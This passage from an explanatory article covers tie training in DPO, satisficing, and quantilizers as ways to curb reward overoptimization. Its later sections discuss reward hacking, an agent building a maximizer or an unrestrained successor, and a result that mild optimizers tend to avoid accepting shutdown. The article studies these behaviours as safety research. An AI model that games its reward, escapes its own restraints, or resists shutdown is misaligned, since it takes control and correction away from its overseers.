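where λ sets the strength of the correction. If the batch contains only these two pairs and λ = 1, the average gap is 5.005 and the weights are 1.002 and 2.998. The trivial pair still has a third of the weight of the important one, so this step alone does little to suppress it.

The version used in practice also trains on the reverse of every pair, with a weight of 1, so the two directions almost cancel for the trivial pair. Minimizing the loss on a pair with weights w and 1 gives P = w/(w + 1), which is 50.05% for the trivial pair and 75% for the important one. Training therefore pushes the model to stay nearly indifferent between nearly equal solutions.

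Zhang and colleagues tested the method on problems such as choosing which places to visit within a travel budget to collect the most prize money. On problems with 100 places, the size used in training, models trained with and without the weighting beat a strong conventional solver by 0.5% and 0.4%, respectively. Without further training, on problems with 500 places, the weighted model fell 7.7% short of the solver and the unweighted one fell 56% short. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of the weights from that of the reversed pairs.

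The method relies on exact rewards. With a learned score, it would reduce the influence of small errors but increase the influence of large ones, since a badly overscored answer would produce a large gap and therefore get a large weight.

### How spurious features gain weight

*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) instead uses ties to make a model ignore spurious features, such as length, which do not determine an answer's true value. Its theory covers DPO with a model whose implied reward is a weighted sum of these features and the causal features that do determine true value. The theory also assumes that training changes the scores only moderately, so that a straight line can approximate the curve relating the score gap to the update.

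A spurious feature can gain weight in two ways. Preferred answers may have more of it on average, or differences in the feature may be correlated with differences in quality. With one feature of each kind, the solution is short. Let μ_c and μ_s be the average amounts by which the preferred answer exceeds the rejected one in quality and in length, and let c be the average product of the two differences. If both differences are scaled to have a mean square of 1, the weight on length, multiplied by β, is

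2(μ_s − c·μ_c) / (1 − c²).

Take μ_c = 0.2 and a correlation of c = 0.5. If μ_s is also 0.2, length gets a weight of 0.27. If μ_s is zero, so that preferred and rejected answers have the same average length, the correlation still gives length a weight of −0.27. Balancing the data for length is therefore not enough to remove its weight. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) acknowledges the same limit in its own method, which cancels the average difference in style but not the correlation.

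Moya and colleagues prove that a nonzero average difference or a nonzero correlation "generically" produces a nonzero spurious weight, that is, unless the two effects cancel. In the example, they cancel at μ_s = 0.1. The exception includes the important case where the difference in length is always a fixed multiple c of the difference in quality plus unrelated noise. Then μ_s = c·μ_c, and the final weight is zero because length doesn't help predict the winner once quality is known. The weight persists when length does help, for instance because raters favor longer answers when the quality is close. Even when the final weight is zero, the first training steps increase the weight on length, so a short run may end before it returns to zero.

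More data of the same kind doesn't help, because the formula contains only averages over the whole distribution of comparisons. Moya and colleagues split the loss on new kinds of data into a part that shrinks as the dataset grows and a part, due to the changed correlations, that doesn't shrink.

### Tie training

Tie training adds pairs of answers with the same true value but different spurious features. The developer labels each pair at random, or includes it twice with opposite labels. The loss function stays the same.

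Giving two equally good answers one label in each direction pushes their scores together. Suppose a model scores the longer answer 2 points higher, which gives it an 88% chance of winning. A label favoring the longer answer widens the gap with a strength of 0.12, while a label favoring the shorter one narrows it with a strength of 0.88. The two balance only when the gap is zero. Because the answers are equal in quality, these pairs don't push the weight on quality either way.

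Moya and colleagues give a formula for the effect when the spurious features are uncorrelated and equally variable. If a fraction a of the pairs are ordinary preferences, and spurious features vary k times as much (in mean square) in the ties as in the ordinary pairs, tie training leaves at most

a / (a + (1 − a)k)

of the original spurious weight. With k = 5, making 10% of the data ties leaves at most 64% of it, and 25% leaves at most 38%.

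Even a partial cut to a reward bonus can greatly reduce how often the trait it favors appears after optimization. In the earlier example, a bonus of 0.05 raised a trait from 1% of answers to 60% at β = 0.01. Cutting the bonus to 38% of that would limit the trait to about 6% of answers.

The proof that tie training reduces the spurious weights requires the assumptions above and a further technical condition on the data. With several spurious features, it guarantees that the model relies less on them overall, but not that the weight on each one is smaller.

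In experiments with linear models, the results matched the formulas. In small neural networks, Moya and colleagues reversed the spurious correlations after training and measured how often the model still picked the better option. With ordinary training, accuracy was about 25%, and increasing the data from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs made no difference. When ties made up a quarter of the data, accuracy reached about 70% once the training set had 32,000 pairs. Ties helped little in small datasets, where ordinary estimation error was the main problem.

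In the third experiment, the researchers trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to recommend one of two hotels. Features such as price, distance and star rating determined which hotel was better. Irrelevant details, such as lobby size and number of employees, were almost perfectly correlated with quality in training. To make ties, the researchers paired hotels of nearly equal value whose irrelevant details differed as much as possible.

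| Training data | Same correlations | Correlations removed | Correlations reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary preferences | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With 30% ties, small contrast in irrelevant details | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With 30% ties, large contrast | 92% | 83% | 87% |

Both kinds of tie added the same amount of data, so quantity alone can't explain why the large contrasts did better. A model fully indifferent to the irrelevant details should score about the same in the last two columns. The higher score with reversed correlations may mean that the model had learned a slight bias against those details, or that the test sets differed in difficulty.

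### Choosing which ties to use

A tie is more useful for training when the model currently rates the two answers further apart. In *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026), when a tie is labelled both ways, with each answer preferred once, the average update is proportional to tanh(m/2), where m is the gap between the model's current ratings. This factor is 0.76 at m = 2 and 0.05 at m = 0.1. At m = 0 it is zero, because the updates from the two labels cancel, and the model learns nothing from the tie.

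The best ranking of ties also depends on how each one would shift all the other weights. Some ties push the weights in a direction that increases reliance on spurious features. Calculating this ranking takes a lot of compute for a large model, so the researchers propose a shortcut. They train a model on ordinary preferences, measure the gap it assigns to each candidate tie, and keep the ties with the largest gaps in either direction. They prove that this is the best choice on average among rules that use only the gaps, if the differences in spurious features follow a Gaussian distribution with the same shape as in the ordinary data. The expected benefit is proportional to m·tanh(m/2), where m is the gap, so a tie with a gap of 2 is expected to be about 300 times as useful as one with a gap of 0.1.

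The shortcut needed far fewer ties than random selection to reach similar or better accuracy when the spurious correlations were reversed. The table compares the number of ties each method needed.

| Task | Ties chosen by largest gap | Ties chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 100 | About 300 |
| Small neural network | 500 | 1,500 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, hotels | 300 | 750 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, emojis | 500 | 750 |

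In the emoji task, the preferred response was always the safer one, and it usually had more emojis in training but fewer in the test. With 500 ties, selecting by gap gave 68.4% accuracy, while selecting at random gave 59.3%. On the hotel task, the figures were 92.1% and 74.6%.

The method reduces the amount of training needed, but it still needs a pool of reliable ties to choose from. Chen and colleagues used nearly the opposite rule in their summarization experiment, treating the pairs with the smallest gaps as ties. That is a sensible way to guess which answers are equal, but by this theory a model learns the least from those pairs.

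### Who decides that two answers are equal?

In the controlled experiments, the researchers knew the true values or changed only details they had defined as irrelevant. With real answers, it is harder to be sure that two are equally good. *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a post by the team that developed the method, suggests letting annotators declare ties, or asking a model to change a response in many ways without changing its quality and having people or other models check the result. The answers only need to be nearly equal in quality, as they were in the hotel experiment.

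Readers of the post objected that training often goes wrong because a bad answer looks good to the judge. The reply concedes that tie training can't correct a judge's mistakes. If careful reviewers decide which answers are equal, tie training can make a model rely less on features that fool hasty reviewers, but it can't do this for features that fool the careful reviewers too.

Training on ties could also reinforce a judge's bias. Suppose a judge unknowingly gives long answers a bonus of 0.1. When this judge rates a long and a short answer as equal, the short one is actually better by 0.1. Training the model to score them equally teaches it to give long answers the same bonus.

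Selecting ties by their gaps makes certification errors more dangerous, because a large gap may mean that the answers really do differ. Suppose 5% of the certified ties are mistakes, and the model's gaps have a standard deviation of 3 on those pairs and 1 on the real ties. Among pairs with a gap above 2 in either direction, about 37% would be mistakes. Training on those mistakes would teach the model to ignore real differences in quality. A developer who selects ties this way should recheck the selected pairs.

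An alternative to labeling near-ties at random is to inspect each one closely and pick the slightly better answer. The post argues that this takes more work and is riskier, because spurious features are most likely to sway a judge when the answers are close.

### Dropping close pairs instead

Discarding close comparisons is simpler and already common. Chen and colleagues note that the Llama 3 developers dropped pairs with similar responses before DPO, and that the Qwen2 developers paired the responses a reward model scored highest and lowest.

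Chen and colleagues' results support this practice if the alternative is to keep close pairs with a single winner. This finding does not necessarily conflict with tie training, which also adds ties to ordinary DPO, because the researchers gave each tied pair a single winner, taken from the quality metric for translations and from the original dataset for summaries. Those labels passed on any bias in the metric or dataset, whereas random labels would not. The researchers also measured performance on the usual task, while tie training helps mainly when correlations change.

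Dropping close pairs removes doubtful labels but gives the model no evidence that any two answers are equal. Models trained only on clear pairs produced both the large gaps on tied translations and the 64% accuracy on hotels with reversed correlations. Dropping close pairs may be enough for a developer who cares only about prompts like those in training. Training on explicit ties has a clearer advantage if an optimizer will act strongly on the remaining gaps, though none of these studies compared the two methods under best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning with a separate reward model.

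### Features that the ties don't cover

Tie training acts only on features that differ between the tied answers. The post presents this as a strength, because developers don't need to name the features. If the ties are varied enough, the tied answers will probably differ in many spurious features that nobody has noticed.

However, if the ties vary in only one feature, the model may learn indifference to that feature alone and rely more on another. Suppose long answers usually contain lists, and both features predict the winner equally well. In a linear model with only these two features, a correlation of 0.8 between them and average differences of 0.2, each gets a scaled weight of 0.22. If many ties then vary length but never lists, the weight on length falls toward zero and the weight on lists rises to 0.40. The total reliance still falls, as it must under the theorem, but the model favors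 lists almost twice as strongly as before.

The published experiments don't test whether training on ties about one irrelevant detail teaches a model to ignore others, because the tests reversed the same details that the ties varied. A direct test would train a model on tied answers that differ only in length, then measure its preference for lists, confident wording and agreement with the user. It should also include kinds of prompts that the ties didn't cover. Moya and colleagues have so far used synthetic or partly synthetic tasks and language models with about a billion parameters, and they leave larger models and real biases such as verbosity and sycophancy for future work.

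## Does settling for "good enough" avoid the problem?

Tie training changes the scores an optimizer acts on. A developer could instead leave the scores alone and change the optimizer to accept any answer that is good enough rather than look for the best. If "red" at 0.71 and "green" at 0.70 are both acceptable, the gap between them should no longer affect which one the optimizer picks.

### Simon's threshold

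The economist Herbert Simon proposed this way of choosing. As Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard recount in *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems* (2015), he wanted a model of rational choice that fits the information and computing power people actually have. In a 1955 paper, he simplified payoffs by considering only whether they reach a threshold. In 1956 he named the idea satisficing, a blend of "satisfy" and "suffice", and illustrated it with a mathematical model of foraging.

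Later researchers have studied satisficing in bandit problems, where an agent repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms, and learns their average rewards only by trying them. The usual measure of failure is regret, the reward an agent loses by not always choosing the best arm. Reverdy and colleagues measure the shortfall from a threshold M instead. Choosing an arm with average reward m then causes a regret of

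max(M − m, 0),

which is zero for every arm that reaches the threshold.

Settling for "good enough" can save a lot of effort in a near-tie. If single rewards have a standard deviation of σ and one arm's average reward is Δ below the best arm's, a good maximizing strategy must try the worse arm about (2σ²/Δ²) · log T times in T rounds. With σ = 0.5 and a million rounds, that is about 7 tries at Δ = 1 and 69,000 at Δ = 0.01. A satisficer whose threshold is below both arms' average rewards never needs to learn which arm is better.

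### What breaks the tie

A threshold turns all acceptable options into an exact tie, so something else has to choose among them. *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* (Tamatsukuri and Takahashi, 2018) compares two satisficers that make this choice in opposite ways. Suppose the threshold is 0.3, and an agent has averaged a reward of 0.4 over seven tries of arm 1 and 0.6 over two tries of arm 2, so both arms are acceptable.

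One satisficer explores at random until some arm passes the threshold, then picks the arm with the highest average, which is arm 2. The other satisficer multiplies each arm's margin over the threshold by the number of times it has tried that arm. It picks arm 1, which gets 7 × 0.1 = 0.7, over arm 2, which gets 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. Each further try at the same average adds another 0.1 to arm 1's total, so this satisficer never switches to arm 2. If the averages are accurate, the first satisficer earns 600 over the next thousand rounds and the second earns 400.

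The second rule sensibly guards against trusting an average from only two tries, which may be luck. But it makes the outcome depend on how many times the agent happened to try each arm early on. If the agent had tried arm 2 three times with the same average, that arm's total would be 0.9 and the agent would have stayed with it instead.

The same thing happens when a model is asked to name a color of the rainbow. Suppose a reward model scores each of the seven correct colors at least 0.60 and "brown" 0.55, and the threshold for an acceptable answer is 0.58. The reference model answers "red" 50% of the time, "blue" 30%, other correct colors 18% and "brown" 2%. The table shows four satisficers that never return an unacceptable answer.

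| How the satisficer chooses | "Red" | "Blue" | Other correct colors |
|---|---|---|---|
| First acceptable color in an alphabetical list | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| First acceptable sample from the reference model | 51% | 31% | 18% |
| At random among the acceptable colors | 14% | 14% | 71% |
| Highest-scoring acceptable color | 100% | 0% | 0% |

A system that keeps looking for the highest score after an answer passes the threshold behaves exactly like a maximizer, so a threshold removes the influence of small score gaps only if the search stops once an answer passes. The threshold also makes small gaps near it decisive. If it is set at 0.58, an answer that scores 0.581 passes and one that scores 0.579 fails.

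Stopping early does reduce the optimizer's curse. In the earlier near-tie, best-of-100 raised the score by 1.28, of which 1.23 was error. Accepting the first answer that scores above average raises it by 0.41, of which 0.39 is error. This loses only about 0.03 of true value and needs two samples on average instead of 100.

### Thresholds in language models

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies satisficing to language models, but only to part of the objective. Its method, SITAlign, maximizes one score, such as helpfulness, while keeping others, such as harmlessness, above a threshold. It adjusts the probability of each next token during text generation, so it requires no retraining.

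To check that a threshold makes sense, the researchers generated 20 responses per prompt with a 7-billion-parameter model and scored them with a reward model for harmlessness. The scores ranged from −36 to 0. GPT-4 judged over 90% of the responses scoring −12 or higher to be harmless. Raising the score further would gain little, so −12 is a reasonable threshold.

The best policy under such constraints has the familiar exponential form, with each secondary score multiplied by a weight λ. If the policy already exceeds a score's threshold, that score's λ is zero and it has no effect. SITAlign approximates the weights because solving for them exactly at every token would take too long.

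On a safety dataset with helpfulness as the main goal, SITAlign beat a leading method that uses a weighted sum of the scores. The margin was 22.3%, measured by how often GPT-4 rated SITAlign's answers at least as helpful. It was about 10% when the goal was helpfulness with a threshold on humor.

These results support using thresholds to balance several goals, but SITAlign still maximizes the helpfulness score and can overreact to near-ties in it. The threshold also applies to an average. If nine in ten of a policy's responses score −6 and the rest get the worst possible score, −36, the average is −9, which still meets a threshold of −12.

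### Quantilizers

In 2015, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organization, proposed the quantilizer, a version of satisficing with a guarantee, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes. A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution, such as the actions a person might take, sorts the options by score, and picks at random from the top fraction q, keeping the options' relative probabilities from the trusted distribution. At q = 1 it imitates the trusted distribution, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximizer over the options in that distribution.

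Suppose the trusted distribution D gives an option y the probability D(y). The top fraction has a total probability of q, so choosing within it multiplies each option's probability by 1/q. Options outside it get zero, and an option on the boundary gets only part of the full amount. The quantilizer's probability Q(y) is therefore at most D(y)/q. If every option has some hidden cost that is never negative, its expected value satisfies

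Σ Q(y) · cost(y) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(y) · cost(y).

The quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution, no matter which outcomes are harmful or how harmful they are. With q = 0.01, an outcome with a one-in-a-million chance under the trusted distribution has at most a one-in-10,000 chance under the quantilizer. If that outcome is the nonsense string that a reward model overscored by 5 points, the quantilizer loses at most 0.0005 points on average because of it, while a maximizer always returns it and loses up to 5 points.

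Taylor also showed that no other strategy with the same limit on harm gets a higher expected score. When no option may become more than 1/q times as likely, a quantilizer maximizes the expected score by raising the probability of the top-scoring option as far as allowed, then the next, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

Unlike a quantilizer, a KL penalty doesn't cap how much more likely an option can become. In the earlier heavy-tailed example, a policy could make extreme rewards a million times more likely while incurring only a small KL penalty. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could make them at most 100 times more likely. *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective* places the two methods at different points in one family of penalties, which ranges from the KL divergence to the logarithm of the largest factor by which any option's probability increases.

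A quantilizer limits rare disasters, but its guarantee is much weaker against ordinary noise, and its chosen answers still have inflated scores. Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 overstate the true value by 0.2 on average, if we count understatements as zero. At q = 0.01, the bound allows an expected overstatement 100 times that, or 20. In the near-tie above, the actual overstatement is about 1.3, slightly more than for best-of-100.

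### The same bound for best-of-n

Best-of-n can return an output only if it is among the n samples, and the chance of this is at most n times the output's probability under the reference model. The proof above then applies with n in place of 1/q. Best-of-100 and a quantilizer with q = 0.01 both make any output at most 100 times as likely, but they distribute the increases differently across outputs. The table assumes that no two outputs have the same score and that each output is rare.

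| | Best-of-100 | Quantilizer, q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of choosing from the top 1% | 63% | 100% |
| Chance of choosing from the top 0.01% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Average percentile of the chosen output | 99.0 | 99.5 |
| KL divergence from the reference model | 3.6 | 4.6 |

At equal bounds, the quantilizer is a stronger optimizer than best-of-100, which is no more likely to pick an extreme output and often returns one from below the top 1%.

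The methods differ more in how they use additional samples. A developer can approximate a quantilizer by drawing N outputs and choosing at random among the best k. Each sample has the same chance of being a particular output and is returned with probability at most 1/k, so no output becomes more than N/k times as likely as it is in a single draw. Choosing among the best 100 of 10,000 samples limits this factor to 100, while best-of-10,000 allows it to reach 10,000.

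Other methods soften best-of-n without a sharp cutoff. Soft best-of-n draws n candidates and picks one at random, favoring higher-scoring ones. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that this requires tuning both n and the softness, and instead proposes best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number of candidates and returns the one with the highest score. Best-of-Poisson has only one setting to tune, and its result is provably close to the best policy under a KL penalty. But it still returns the top-scoring candidate in each batch, even when another scores almost the same.

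*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests soft best-of-n on models that turn images and instructions into a robot's actions. Without selection, the model completed 43.8% of tasks safely. With 75 candidates, some soft settings raised this by about 8 to 9 percentage points, but very soft selection lost most of the gain. No setting was best for both task completion and safety violations under every type of scoring error, and the paper calls the benefit modest.

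### Near-ties inside the top fraction and at its edge

A quantilizer ignores differences in score within its top fraction. If "red" and "indigo" both qualify and the reference model produces "red" 99 times as often, so does the quantilizer. Best-of-100 still favors higher-ranked outputs within that fraction, and is about 2.4 times as likely to return an output at the 99.9th percentile as one at the 99th.

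Small score gaps matter at the edge of the top fraction. Suppose the reference model answers "red" 50% of the time, "green" 30% and "indigo" 20%, with scores of 0.71, 0.70 and 0.69, and q = 0.6. "Red" fits entirely within the top 60%, so its probability becomes 0.5/0.6, or 83%. "Green" gets the remaining 17% and "indigo" gets nothing. If the score for "green" rises by 0.02, "green" moves to first place and the two answers each get 50%, so a third of the probability shifts from "red" to "green".

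*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) lets the designer order exact ties arbitrarily. The cost bound holds for every order, but the order can affect behavior. If the three colors tied exactly and "indigo" came first, its share would be 33% instead of zero. A designer could avoid this by dividing the probability among tied options in proportion to their probabilities under the reference model.

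Moving one long answer across the edge usually changes little because its probability is so low, but a bias toward a trait can move many answers at once. The earlier trait appears in 1% of answers and adds 0.05 to the score. If the other differences in score have a standard deviation of 0.5, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 raises the trait's share only to about 1.3%, compared with 60% under a KL penalty of β = 0.01. But if all the other differences are smaller than 0.05, answers with the trait fill the whole top 1%, so its share becomes 100%. With q = 0.1, it would be 10%. Quantilizing reduces the effect of a small bias when answers differ clearly in score, but in a near-tie only the cap limits that effect.

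### Aiming for a level instead of a maximum

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that is given a range of acceptable results instead of a score to maximize. The range can cover several quantities at once. For example, the agent might be asked to buy ten pieces of fruit for at most one euro each. It must keep the expected total of each quantity within the range.

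With a single quantity, the agent first chooses any candidate action. If that action would put the expected total outside the range, the agent mixes it with one that would miss the range on the other side. Suppose the range is 5 to 6, and the chosen action yields 8 while another yields 3. The agent gives the chosen action the highest probability that keeps the average in range, which is 60%, because 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 3 = 6. It then works out a new range for the next step, so that the whole plan still meets the original one.

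The guarantee applies only to the average. In this example, the agent gets either 8 or 3, never a result between 5 and 6. Dima and colleagues suggest choosing actions that keep the variance low.

The agent's free choice of a candidate is a tie-breaker, and the designer can decide what it should favor. Dima and colleagues propose several criteria, including staying close to a default policy and avoiding states from which the agent could make the future very unpredictable. They advise against fully optimizing any of these criteria, since that could bring back the problems of maximization. Instead, they have the agent choose at random, with a higher probability for safer actions.

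A satisficer that wants at least a certain expected total is a special case whose range extends to the highest total possible. The algorithm shrinks the range as it proceeds, so an agent that starts as a satisficer can end up avoiding the maximum in later steps. Dima and colleagues prove that the method meets any feasible range, but they assume a small environment whose workings the agent already knows, and they do not apply the method to language models.

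### Where does the trusted distribution come from?

A quantilizer can multiply the trusted distribution's risks by up to 1/q, so its safety depends on that distribution. For a language model, the obvious trusted distribution is the reference model. If the reference model gives a harmful answer one time in a million, q = 0.01 keeps the risk to at most one in 10,000. If it does so one time in 100, the same q allows harmful answers every time.

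Human behavior is another candidate, but a very accurate model of one person might predict a single action with near certainty, leaving almost nothing to choose from. A model that has lost variety in training has the same problem. A wider distribution, drawn from many people or an earlier version of the model, offers more options but may include more bad ones.

Even with a good distribution, whether a quantilizer has a useful guarantee depends on how the proxy reward can err. Carey proves that the quantilizer's guarantee is the best available if the proxy reward can overstate the true value but not understate it by more than a fixed amount. If understatements have no limit, large ones can cancel out equally large overstatements in the average error. For example, suppose the proxy reward is 10 too low for half the options and 10 too high for the rest. The average error is zero, but a quantilizer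 with q = 0.5 may choose only from the overrated half. If errors have no limit in either direction, only imitation has a guarantee.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading scores. One rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, though the real aim was to move forward without falling. On all three tasks, quantilizers trained on human demonstrations achieved more of the real aim than reinforcement learning did. But only one quantilizer, with q = 0.01 on the hopping task, clearly beat plain imitation. On the other two tasks, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation, even though one of them, a pinball game, was the only task for which the theory gave a guarantee. Carey notes that the trained agents only approximated true quantilizers.

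### How small should q be?

If the proxy reward never understates the true value and overstates it by k on average under the trusted distribution, a quantilizer's expected true value is at least its expected score minus k/q. A smaller q raises both the expected score and k/q. *When to use quantilization* points out that imitation is best when the scores are flat, because selecting by score can't help then and may do harm. The table applies the formula to Gaussian scores with a mean of zero and k = 0.01.

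| Standard deviation of the scores | q = 1 | q = 0.2 | q = 0.02 | q = 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.01 | 1.35 | 1.92 | −1.8 |
| 0.1 | −0.01 | 0.09 | −0.26 | −4.7 |
| 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.04 | −0.48 | −5.0 |

Of these four settings, q = 0.02 gives the best guarantee when scores vary widely, but imitating is best when scores are almost equal. A developer who used the same q for every prompt would optimize too hard on near-ties. A fixed score threshold has a similar effect. Accepting the first sample above the threshold amounts to quantilizing with q equal to the share of samples that pass, so the risk factor is about 1 on a prompt where almost every sample passes and a million on a prompt where one in a million does.

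In practice, nobody knows k exactly, and lowering q can seem to improve performance until a rare failure appears. Some people have suggested also discarding the very top of the distribution, where scores are most inflated. *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?* notes that a designer who knew the distributions of true values and errors could calculate the best percentile. But the answer can be very sensitive to small mistakes in the assumed distributions.

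*Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that quantilizing adds danger as fast as it adds ability, and takes a lot of computation. If the reference model solves a hard problem once in a million attempts, a quantilizer needs a q of about one in a million to solve it reliably, and the bound then allows a one-in-a-million disaster to become certain. The bound describes the worst case, in which the disaster also scores highly, so the actual risk may be much lower. The objection also matters less for near-ties, where a tiny q gains little.

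### Do many small choices add up?

The factor 1/q applies to one decision. If an agent quantilizes separately at each step, each step can multiply the probability of a particular sequence by up to 1/q. Choosing each token with q = 0.5 could make a given 20-token answer about a million times as likely. Quantilizing once over complete answers with the same q limits the factor to 2.

MIRI reports Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers do poorly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to repeated decisions and gives an efficient algorithm, but it has to assume that the harm from each step is independent of the other steps. That assumption fails when several steps that are harmless on their own combine into a harmful plan.

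### Would the agent keep its own restraint?

An agent that only wants a good enough result might build a maximizer to get it, since maximizing is an effective way to pass a threshold. MIRI replies that a quantilizer would rarely do this if its trusted distribution of actions makes delegating to a maximizer very unlikely.

The reply depends on which plans count as normal. If 1% of the plans that engineers would consider for a task involve running a powerful optimizer, and those plans score best, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 will always choose one. A quantilizer also won't necessarily keep its method when it rewrites itself or designs a successor. Designers would have to make unrestrained successors rare in the trusted distribution too, or prevent such changes by other means.

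### Does mild optimization still favor power?

In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) proves that many kinds of decision-maker tend to keep their options open. These include decision-makers that choose only by the expected utility of outcomes, as satisficers and quantilizers can.

For example, suppose an agent can accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose between two others. The three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0, which can be assigned in six ways. A satisficer with a threshold of 3 chooses at random between the outcomes worth 10 and 5. In the two cases where shutdown is worth 0, it always stays on. In the other four, shutdown and staying on each offer one acceptable outcome, so it stays on half the time. No assignment makes it more likely to accept shutdown than to stay on. A quantilizer that starts from equal probabilities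 and samples from the top third always chooses the outcome worth 10, so it stays on in four of the six cases.

Random tie-breaking therefore favors whichever kind of outcome is more numerous. In realistic environments, an agent with more power can usually reach more outcomes, so the tendency may be much stronger than in this example.

Turner's result is a count of possible goals, and designers don't choose goals at random. Turner adds that the result is no cause for concern if the agent's goals match human interests, and that it doesn't apply if changing the goal can't redirect the agent's choices in the required way. How often a quantilizer resists shutdown also depends heavily on the trusted distribution. The example gave all three outcomes equal probability, but if resisting shutdown has a probability of only 1 in 1,000 under the trusted distribution, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 resists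 at most one time in 100. Designers can also use the safety criteria that Dima and colleagues propose to favor low-impact actions directly, instead of relying on a random choice among acceptable ones.
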